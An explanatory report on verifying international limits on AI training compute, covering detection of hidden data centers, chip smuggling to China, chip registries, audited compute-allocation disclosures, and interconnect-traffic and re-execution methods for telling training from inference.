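Distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, can score far better than their own training compute would suggest. In April 2026 a US House committee accused China of extracting "frontier capabilities" from American developers through industrial-scale fraud (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). If a Chinese company had improved its model that way, estimating its training compute from benchmark scores could lead to a false accusation of a large secret training run. A developer could also secretly train a model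 above the limit and release only a small one distilled from it, which would look legal.

Monitoring only the best-known developers would leave most of the world's AI chips unexamined. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably use less than half of the world's total.

### How many chips have a known owner

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten try to work out how small a hidden cluster outsiders could find. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that finding undeclared chips fails first as the compute threshold falls. A monitor on a chip works at any threshold, but a lower threshold means searching for smaller buildings, which are harder to find.

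Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as about a quarter of the world's total.) Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million to particular companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, whom it counts as one group, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify many of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

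The real limit could be higher. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides up estimated sales using company disclosures, press reports and market researchers' figures, rather than tracing individual chips to their owners. The tally covers ownership, not use, and its figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. A government could also hide its companies' known chips by moving them to a secret site.

Finding the buildings is harder than naming the owners. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified facilities that housed 15% of the chips. By December 3, 2026, it estimated in its *Methodology* that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. That is fast progress for a small group using mostly public sources. But Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites and has focused on the United States, where local governments post building and air-quality permits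 online. It warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together provide significant compute.

### Cooling equipment and power

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI expects such power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time if the analyst identifies the equipment correctly. Its analysts once mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and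 got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating in August 2026, partly because an image showed its cooling fans spinning. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that infrared images may help too, because a busy data center stays at a fairly steady temperature all day, but they doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others.

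Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs are weaker at smaller sites. The last three columns of the table below show how long each cluster would take to reach a given amount of training compute at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider would see | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
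| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

Training in an 8-bit format could halve these times.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents uses chillers instead, which are common on mid-size commercial buildings, so they stand out less.

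The claim that outsiders can usually find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents relies mainly on one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It identified every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the detection threshold could be nearer 3,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

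There are also reasons to think the test was too easy. The classifier only had to label the images it was given, whereas a verifier would have to search a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged one large building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads in a country with a million large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained image analyst, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Amazon's standard data center design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but for now it is an exception to the rule that large clusters are easy to recognize.

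Electricity records provide a separate check. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand stays high around the clock. But demand also stays high at smelters, paper mills, chip factories and the 137 American cryptocurrency mines on a government list, which average 75 megawatts. A utility will notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it can't tell from the load that the customer is training AI. A load of 0.1 megawatts won't stand out among millions of customers. Foreign governments also need the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power may not appear in the records at all.

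A cluster's power use also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built with the same Huawei chips would need about 21 megawatts, compared with roughly 14 if built with H100s, so it should be easier to find.

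### What a hidden site could train

A training run that broke a limit of 10^27 FLOP would probably need a site large enough to detect, unless the developer could spread the run over many sites. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break a limit of 10^25 within a year, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. A container of chips is enough to break Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24, so searching from outside can do little to enforce a limit that low.

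All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They did not investigate concealment thoroughly and consider its effect very uncertain. A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in three days and 10^27 in under ten months.

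The verifier has much longer than three days to find the site, however, because someone has to build it first. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and satellite images are most useful during construction. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a new data center were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The same month, aerial photographs of xAI's data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for 15. Analysts knew where to look in both cases, though, and they would have much less to see if a government moved chips into an existing building.

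In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge a seabed cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents a comparatively unlikely way to cheat, and consider hidden sites on land the more likely danger. One reason the seabed is unlikely is that large training runs need constant repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

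### Chips that have already escaped control

American export controls have inadvertently tested whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute. If someone could assemble all those chips in one place, the chips would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 44 days.

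Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that, according to indictments and press investigations, disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases, it got about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, which gave about 700,000. The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists have noticed, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%.

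Comparing records from different countries sometimes exposes a gap, as the growth-medium invoices did in Iraq. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

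*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September study for the research organization C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three routes. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months as part of larger contracts. In the second, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third ran through companies with obscure ownership, such as Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Kondi writes that her findings almost certainly understate the total. The 56 chips are a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's figure of 660,000, which suggests that public records are more useful for tracing routes than for counting chips.

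Much of this evidence exists because the buyers didn't try to hide their purchases. John Costello (2026) of the data company WireScreen found Nvidia products named in procurement notices that the Chinese military had published itself. A government cheating on a treaty would presumably stop publishing such notices. But selling these chips inside China is legal, and a treaty could oblige Beijing to help stop the trade. That would hinder private smugglers but not a secret government project.

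Small chip shipments matter more when the threshold for training compute is low. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over an alleged scheme to sell 130 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips, enough for a site to reach 10^25 FLOP within a year.

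### Chips that China makes itself

Chips made and used in China leave no customs records. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in 2025, at least by rated specifications. In June 2026 the Chinese government was drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centers over five years, with at least 80% of the core technology coming from local suppliers, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

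Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. China is therefore unlikely to build a secret rival to the entire American industry. It could more easily spare enough chips for one hidden cluster, since the known site at Horinger alone could reach 10^25 FLOP in under four days.

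Two estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips roughly agree. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the owner tally plus 660,000 smuggled ones make about 9% of the world's supply, while Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs and production data puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%. The periods differ slightly, and the same group made all the estimates, but the agreement is modest evidence against a very large undiscovered stock. The comparison could still easily miss a cluster big enough to matter, because one percentage point of the world's supply is about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

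### What insiders could reveal

A large cluster needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, who may notice signs of undeclared training that satellites can't detect. Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers of specialized data center equipment may also have useful records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect whistleblowers to help most with large sites, because small ones employ fewer people.

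Suppose 200 people understand what a secret project is for, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If each person on a secret training project has a 0.5% chance of exposing it each year, a project with 20 people has about a 10% chance of exposure each year. The 0.5% rate is only a guess, and the Soviet example suggests a much lower one. Vladimir Pasechnik defected 16 years after the founding of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. If even 1,000 of its staff had understood its purpose, that was one major defection in 16,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 people would have about a 1% chance of exposure each year. AI researchers today travel more and have more contacts abroad than Soviet weapons scientists did, but nobody has measured how much difference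 this makes.

Electronic spying may be more useful for confirming a suspicion about a site than for finding one. The heavy data traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a careful operator could suppress most outside signs. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby. An intelligence service could learn much more by recruiting an employee or breaking into a company's systems. It is impossible to judge from public sources how often that would succeed.

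### Testing whether outsiders can find hidden clusters

A blind trial could replace much of this guesswork. A government would choose a region, list its data centers in secret and ask independent teams to find them using satellite images, trade data and any other information a foreign verifier could realistically get. The organizers would record which sites each team found, how long it took and how many other buildings it mistook for data centers. A team that found all 29 of 29 sites of a given size could be 95% confident of detecting more than 90% of similar ones.

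Even without a secret list, two teams working separately could estimate how much both had missed. If one found 80 sites and the other 75, with 60 on both lists, the usual estimate of the total would be

80 × 75 ÷ 60 = 100

Together the teams would have found 95 sites, leaving about five undetected. This estimate is too low if some sites are hard for every team to find, as disguised sites would be. The trial should therefore include some sites that a third team has tried to conceal. Intelligence agencies could run the same test with their own methods and publish only the detection rates.

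If searchers reliably found disguised clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, governments could be fairly confident that no single secret site was about to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, searchers would need to find clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents just as reliably. Finding clusters of that size would still not be enough for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a single container of chips can reach it in about ten months.

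## Can every chip and its computing time be accounted for?

A verifier who has tracked a chip since it left the factory doesn't have to search for it with satellites, and can ask its owner to explain how it was used. Compute accounting therefore needs separate records of chips and chip-hours. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the goal as proving a negative, which a developer does by showing that none of its jobs contributed to a forbidden run and that those jobs add up to everything its data centers could have done. Under Scher and Thiergart's slightly weaker requirement, the developer only has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

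### From the factory to the data center

Keeping a record of every chip is manageable because only a few companies, listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, make the essential parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the packaging step that joins memory and processor into one AI chip. There are few enough factories that governments could monitor them all and halt production at any plant whose output they can't track.

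A registry would give every chip a unique identity at the factory and record each change of owner and location until the chip is destroyed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium and rates a registry as feasible in the near term. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international body, which would carry out surprise audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would also require resellers to report transfers.

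One company's records can also be used to check another's. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers sold six million stacks, enough for a million chips. If 3% to 7% of assembled chips normally fail testing, the packager should have shipped between 930,000 and 970,000. It could divert almost 40,000 good chips and still report a believable failure rate. If those chips were H100s, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch workers destroy them.

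### Where chips drop out of the records

Chips become harder to follow after the first sale. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them. Others go through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that under American export law, Nvidia is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips or ignored obvious warning signs. They rate tracing chips through shipping documents as low in effectiveness, because sellers can forge the documents.

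American export records show what a buyer has received, which may differ from what it still has. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for the government, but foreign data centers in a program for approved users must keep one and report twice a year.

Even a visit may not reveal that chips are missing. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they replaced servers that had already left for China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment runs and look for tampered labels.

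They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back particular chips chosen at random. Random checks of this kind are surprisingly powerful. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registered million, 300 checks have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of them:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

With 1,000 chips missing, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. But a missing chip doesn't prove cheating, because chips also break or get lost. If honest owners are also missing 1% of their chips, the checks won't reveal which owner has a secret cluster. A registry would therefore need strict rules for broken chips, such as requiring owners to keep each one until an inspector has seen it.

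Perhaps a million chips sold before the registry opened have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, a verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. The old stock would shrink as chips failed, but it would stay dangerous if the compute needed for a forbidden model fell faster than the stock did. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors, because monitoring TSMC doesn't account for chips made in Chinese factories.

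### Balancing the hours

The second set of books covers what the chips did. For any period, the hours have to balance:

chips × hours = chip-hours on declared jobs + idle chip-hours + unexplained chip-hours

A cluster of 1,000 chips supplies 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the owner records 650,000 chip-hours on declared jobs and 50,000 as idle, 20,000 are unexplained, enough to run about 28 chips on undeclared work for the full 30 days.

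An auditor calculates training compute by multiplying the chips' busy hours by their peak speed and their utilization, the share of that peak they reach. Utilization is harder to determine than peak speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) compares the utilization reported by training software with readings from counters inside the chips. In one case the software reported 54% and the counters showed 26%, because the software had miscalculated the size of part of the model. In another, the software reported 25% and the counters showed 16%. After engineers corrected the software's formula in the second case, its figures for later runs of a similar model agreed with the counters to within 3% or 4%.

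These were honest mistakes by people who wanted to know how efficient their clusters were. An auditor who accepted the 54% would have credited the job with more than twice the work it did, and would have missed spare capacity equal to half the credited work. The counters are a better source, provided the owner can't tamper with them.

### How a company would disclose its compute

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies start keeping records of their chips and computing time now. Lifland calls the reports "verified compute allocation disclosures". A week later, Dean and Larsen described how a company could produce them.

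The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include links to the code and data and identify any AI agent that launched the job, since agents now start many jobs themselves. For inference, it would include the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output would later be used for training.

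Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI software and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they could make the company's models more capable. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet switched on.

The table gives the full breakdown for Dean and Larsen's two hypothetical companies.

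| Use of compute | Racing | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with outputs later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe, say, 30 projects drawn at random from the research it had classed as harmless, with bigger projects more likely to be drawn. If a tenth of that compute had really gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

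An outside auditor would then check the logged compute and use the registry of chips to look for any compute the company had left out. Without the registry, the auditor could find every logged hour correct and never learn about a data center missing from the log.

### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures. Nobody has tested that figure, and Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly, without much confidence in any single detail.

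Take a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed. In 30 days they supply

10^5 × 10^15 × (2.6 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

If the company misreports 6% of that, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month is unaccounted for. The company could then pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in five days and a limit of 10^25 in about seven weeks. Reaching 10^27 would take 13 years.

An error of this size is tolerable if the goal is to slow a company down, because most of the slowdown would remain. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. A company that hid another 6% would be using 21% of its compute for capabilities research, still less than a third of the 66% in the racing example.

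A ban leaves less room for error because it sets an absolute FLOP limit that a single run can violate. The table shows how small the error must be for a year's unexplained compute to stay below each limit. The second company's 1.5 million H100-equivalents fall within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

| Limit on one training run | Largest safe error, 100,000 H100-equivalents | Largest safe error, 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
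|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | 0.005% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79% | 5% |

At the larger company, a 6% error would be too big even for the most generous limit. It would leave out 90,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Records that were 94% accurate could therefore miss the training of an entire frontier model, and the same percentage error would leave more computing unaccounted for as the company bought more chips.

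These figures are a worst case. A cheater might not be able to use all of the error, because stray hours scattered over thousands of jobs are hard to combine into one training run. Honest mistakes also tend to cancel out over time. If each month's error were typically 6% and unrelated to the other months' errors, the average over a year would be about 1.7% (6% ÷ √12). A secret run would need a surplus every month, which auditors could look for. Even a 1.7% error is too large for a limit of 10^25 FLOP, so a limit that low requires evidence about what individual chips were computing as well as accurate totals.

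### What counts as capabilities research

Lifland wants to restrict research as well as large training runs, because a rule that only delayed the runs would let companies keep improving their methods. They could then apply all the improvements at once when the next run was allowed. But restricting research means someone has to decide which research makes AI more capable.

Dean and Larsen's definition covers any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer. This includes training stronger models, experimenting on algorithms, and generating or filtering training data. They admit they can't draw a sharp line, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make much progress on capabilities with the compute it labels as something else.

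That condition may be hard to meet. A team that learns why a model misunderstands instructions has made it both safer and more useful. If the definition of capabilities research includes such work, a cap also limits safety work. If the definition excludes it, the company has a reason to describe its best research as safety work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly warns that poorly chosen rules about what counts toward compute thresholds could discourage developers from managing risks responsibly.

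The AI Futures Project had suggested a way around this in August 2026. Companies would use a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, for research whose code and results they had to publish, with few exceptions. Auditors would check that the research was published rather than judge each project's purpose, and companies would gain little from using this share for capabilities work because they would have to publish it. The think tank IFP proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources away from them only after a threshold has been crossed. This narrower approach would leave less research to classify, but it would give companies more freedom to keep improving their models in other ways.

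### Auditors and penalties

An auditor needs enough access to notice what a company has left out of its log, which is much more than a financial auditor usually sees. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has started working with outside evaluators who have "employee-like access". He wants a law to require such evaluators at other frontier developers. Lifland would like auditors to have government support, which would help if a company tried to dismiss an auditor who asked awkward questions.

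Few existing institutions could help with this accounting. Avellar and Grunewald note that the American export control agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and that there is no system for accrediting private auditors to check on exported chips. A developer could also rent chips from someone outside the audit, which Dean and Larsen count among the loopholes that worry them most. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns more generally that ordinary accounting may fail to detect deliberate misstatements.

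The penalty for false reports must also be large enough to deter them. Dean and Larsen would begin by making the disclosures part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. As signed in 2025, that law caps fines at $1 million per violation. With a 50% chance of detection, such a fine deters only cheating worth less than $500,000, and a frontier model is worth far more. So they want to move the reports as soon as possible into financial filings, where false statements can lead to investor lawsuits and prison for executives, or into a regulation with serious penalties.

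Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who had to vouch for the numbers would have the company check its records carefully. This would help expose employees misusing compute without their bosses' knowledge. It would help much less if the executives themselves were lying, or if a government had ordered the secret run and controlled the courts. In an agreement between countries, the other parties would have to impose the penalty.

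### What companies have published so far

By early December 2026, no company had published a complete, independently checked account of its compute. Anthropic had come closest. In September it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies report three measures, including compute allocation. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

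Anthropic's own figures covered a single week, July 13 to 20. Safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those are shares of research compute, so they don't show how many chips were involved. To verify them, outsiders would need published definitions of the categories and a chance to rerun the classification on a random sample of jobs, according to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary for PyTorchKR.

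Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October shows how much it spends on compute overall. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated less than a third on serving customers. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call the filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances, but complain that it omitted Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

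Without those prices, outsiders can only roughly estimate how many chips the money paid for. If Anthropic paid $3 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the bill would have covered about 700,000 of them running nonstop for six months. At $1.50, it would have covered 1.4 million, a difference far larger than a 6% error.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI released its figures in November, and Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much compute a company used for that stage.

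Three days later, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) made a simpler request, asking companies to disclose how much compute they used to train each model. Companies already know this number and could publish it immediately. Auditors could then compare the declared total with the chip-hours in the logs, but only for models the company had chosen to reveal.

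## Can inspectors tell training from inference on chips they monitor?

A log can account for every chip-hour and still be false, because the chips' owner decides which hours to label as inference. To check the labels, inspectors need evidence from the machines. One useful measurement is the traffic on the cables between machines, because large-scale training sends far more data over them than inference does.

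### Why training needs more communication

Developers train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on a different batch of text. After every batch, each copy calculates its gradients, the corrections to each parameter that would improve its predictions. The copies then exchange and average their gradients so that they all make the same change. Without this exchange, they would become different models.

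Copies of a model that serve users have no data to exchange, because each one processes its prompts independently of the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients takes up

(6.71 × 10^11) × 2 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12 bytes

Each node, a group of closely connected chips, has to send that much and receive as much again at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, or roughly 10^11. For inference, they assume a node of 72 chips that each process up to 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

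72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

Training therefore needs around 100,000 times as much communication between nodes as inference. A verifier could measure this traffic and investigate when it is too high, or install a device that caps it. Under a cap of one megabyte per second, a single exchange of gradients for this model would take more than two weeks.

The cap can't apply inside a node, because even inference with one copy of a large model may require dozens of chips to communicate constantly. A node could therefore train a model on its own. A node of 72 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 13 months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 11 years to reach 10^25, so this gap matters mainly for the lowest of the proposed limits.

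### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two nodes with two Nvidia A100 chips each. As examples of forbidden work, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. For permitted work, they used other models to answer questions and generate images and short videos.

The nodes exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second during training and about 10 kilobytes per second when answering questions. Among the inference tasks, generating images came closest to the researchers' chosen limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, but this happens only occasionally and in one direction, so a verifier could make an exception for it, perhaps after checking the weights on its own server.

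The researchers then tried DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method designed for slow connections. Each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the nodes combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

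A more careful cheater would send the data slowly. But the prototype also raises an alarm if more than 2 gigabytes pass in an hour, so moving 100 gigabytes unnoticed would take 50 hours. The ordinary training run, which moved 10 terabytes at about 2 gigabytes per second, must have taken around an hour and a half. The limit would have slowed the cheater about 35-fold. That is a strong deterrent, but less than the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin have in mind. Compressing the data would reduce the delay.

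The tests didn't cover two kinds of training that need less communication. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts a small set of parameters instead of the whole model, so the nodes have less to exchange. In reinforcement learning, a developer could generate the model's attempts at tasks on monitored chips while a hidden cluster calculated the updates. The monitored chips would need new weights after each update. Sending all 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would take almost eight days at 1 megabyte per second, but sending only a small set of changes could be much quicker. A verifier would therefore have to limit what enters a node as well as what leaves it.

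The prototype's greatest weakness is that it runs as software on the prover's own computers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the prover could report false numbers. A separate device would be harder to fool, and they report that the engineering company Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses separate network processors to limit the traffic of each tray of chips.

### Running declared work again

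A traffic limit can stop copies of a model from exchanging gradients, but it can't show which model the chips are running. A verifier can check that through re-execution, which means repeating a declared job on trusted machines and comparing the results.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a protocol for detecting large training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they held, and developers would keep records of their training runs. If an inspector found a snapshot, the developer would have to show which run had produced it, and the inspector could repeat parts of that run to check the claim. A large run uses thousands of chips, so inspectors would need to examine only a few. But the protocol works only if owners can't stop their chips from saving snapshots.

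*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* moves the recording outside the chips, to devices that inspectors could add to existing data centers. Its draft design works like this:

1. Inspectors divide the chips into pods of a few hundred and make sure that data can enter or leave a pod only through cables they monitor.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the traffic and converts it into hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the data. The tap signs the hashes and sends them to the verifier. The prover keeps the data, along with a list of the jobs they belong to.
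3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
4. The data go into a sealed evaluation room inside the prover's own data center. The prover, the verifier and a third party each have a computer there that they trust. All three computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the job.
5. If the computers agree, the room releases a very short result. If they disagree, it releases nothing and an investigation begins.

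The prover can't prepare for a challenge, because it doesn't know which records the verifier will choose. It also can't rewrite the records afterward, because the verifier already has their hashes.

The prover also needs protection from the verifier's equipment. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything a tap sends out. The prover can then recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap has leaked nothing else. Both sides can inspect a splitter much more easily than a computer chip. According to the design's author, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival nuclear powers could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

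The sealed room poses a greater risk because the verifier's computer handles model weights and customers' data there. The computer could even leak information by failing on purpose, since each failure can carry one bit. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

The inspectors also have to stop data from leaving a pod by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines. The author thinks they could reduce this leakage to kilobits per second but probably not to zero. That may be enough to prevent training, because at one kilobit per second, a single exchange of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about 340 years.

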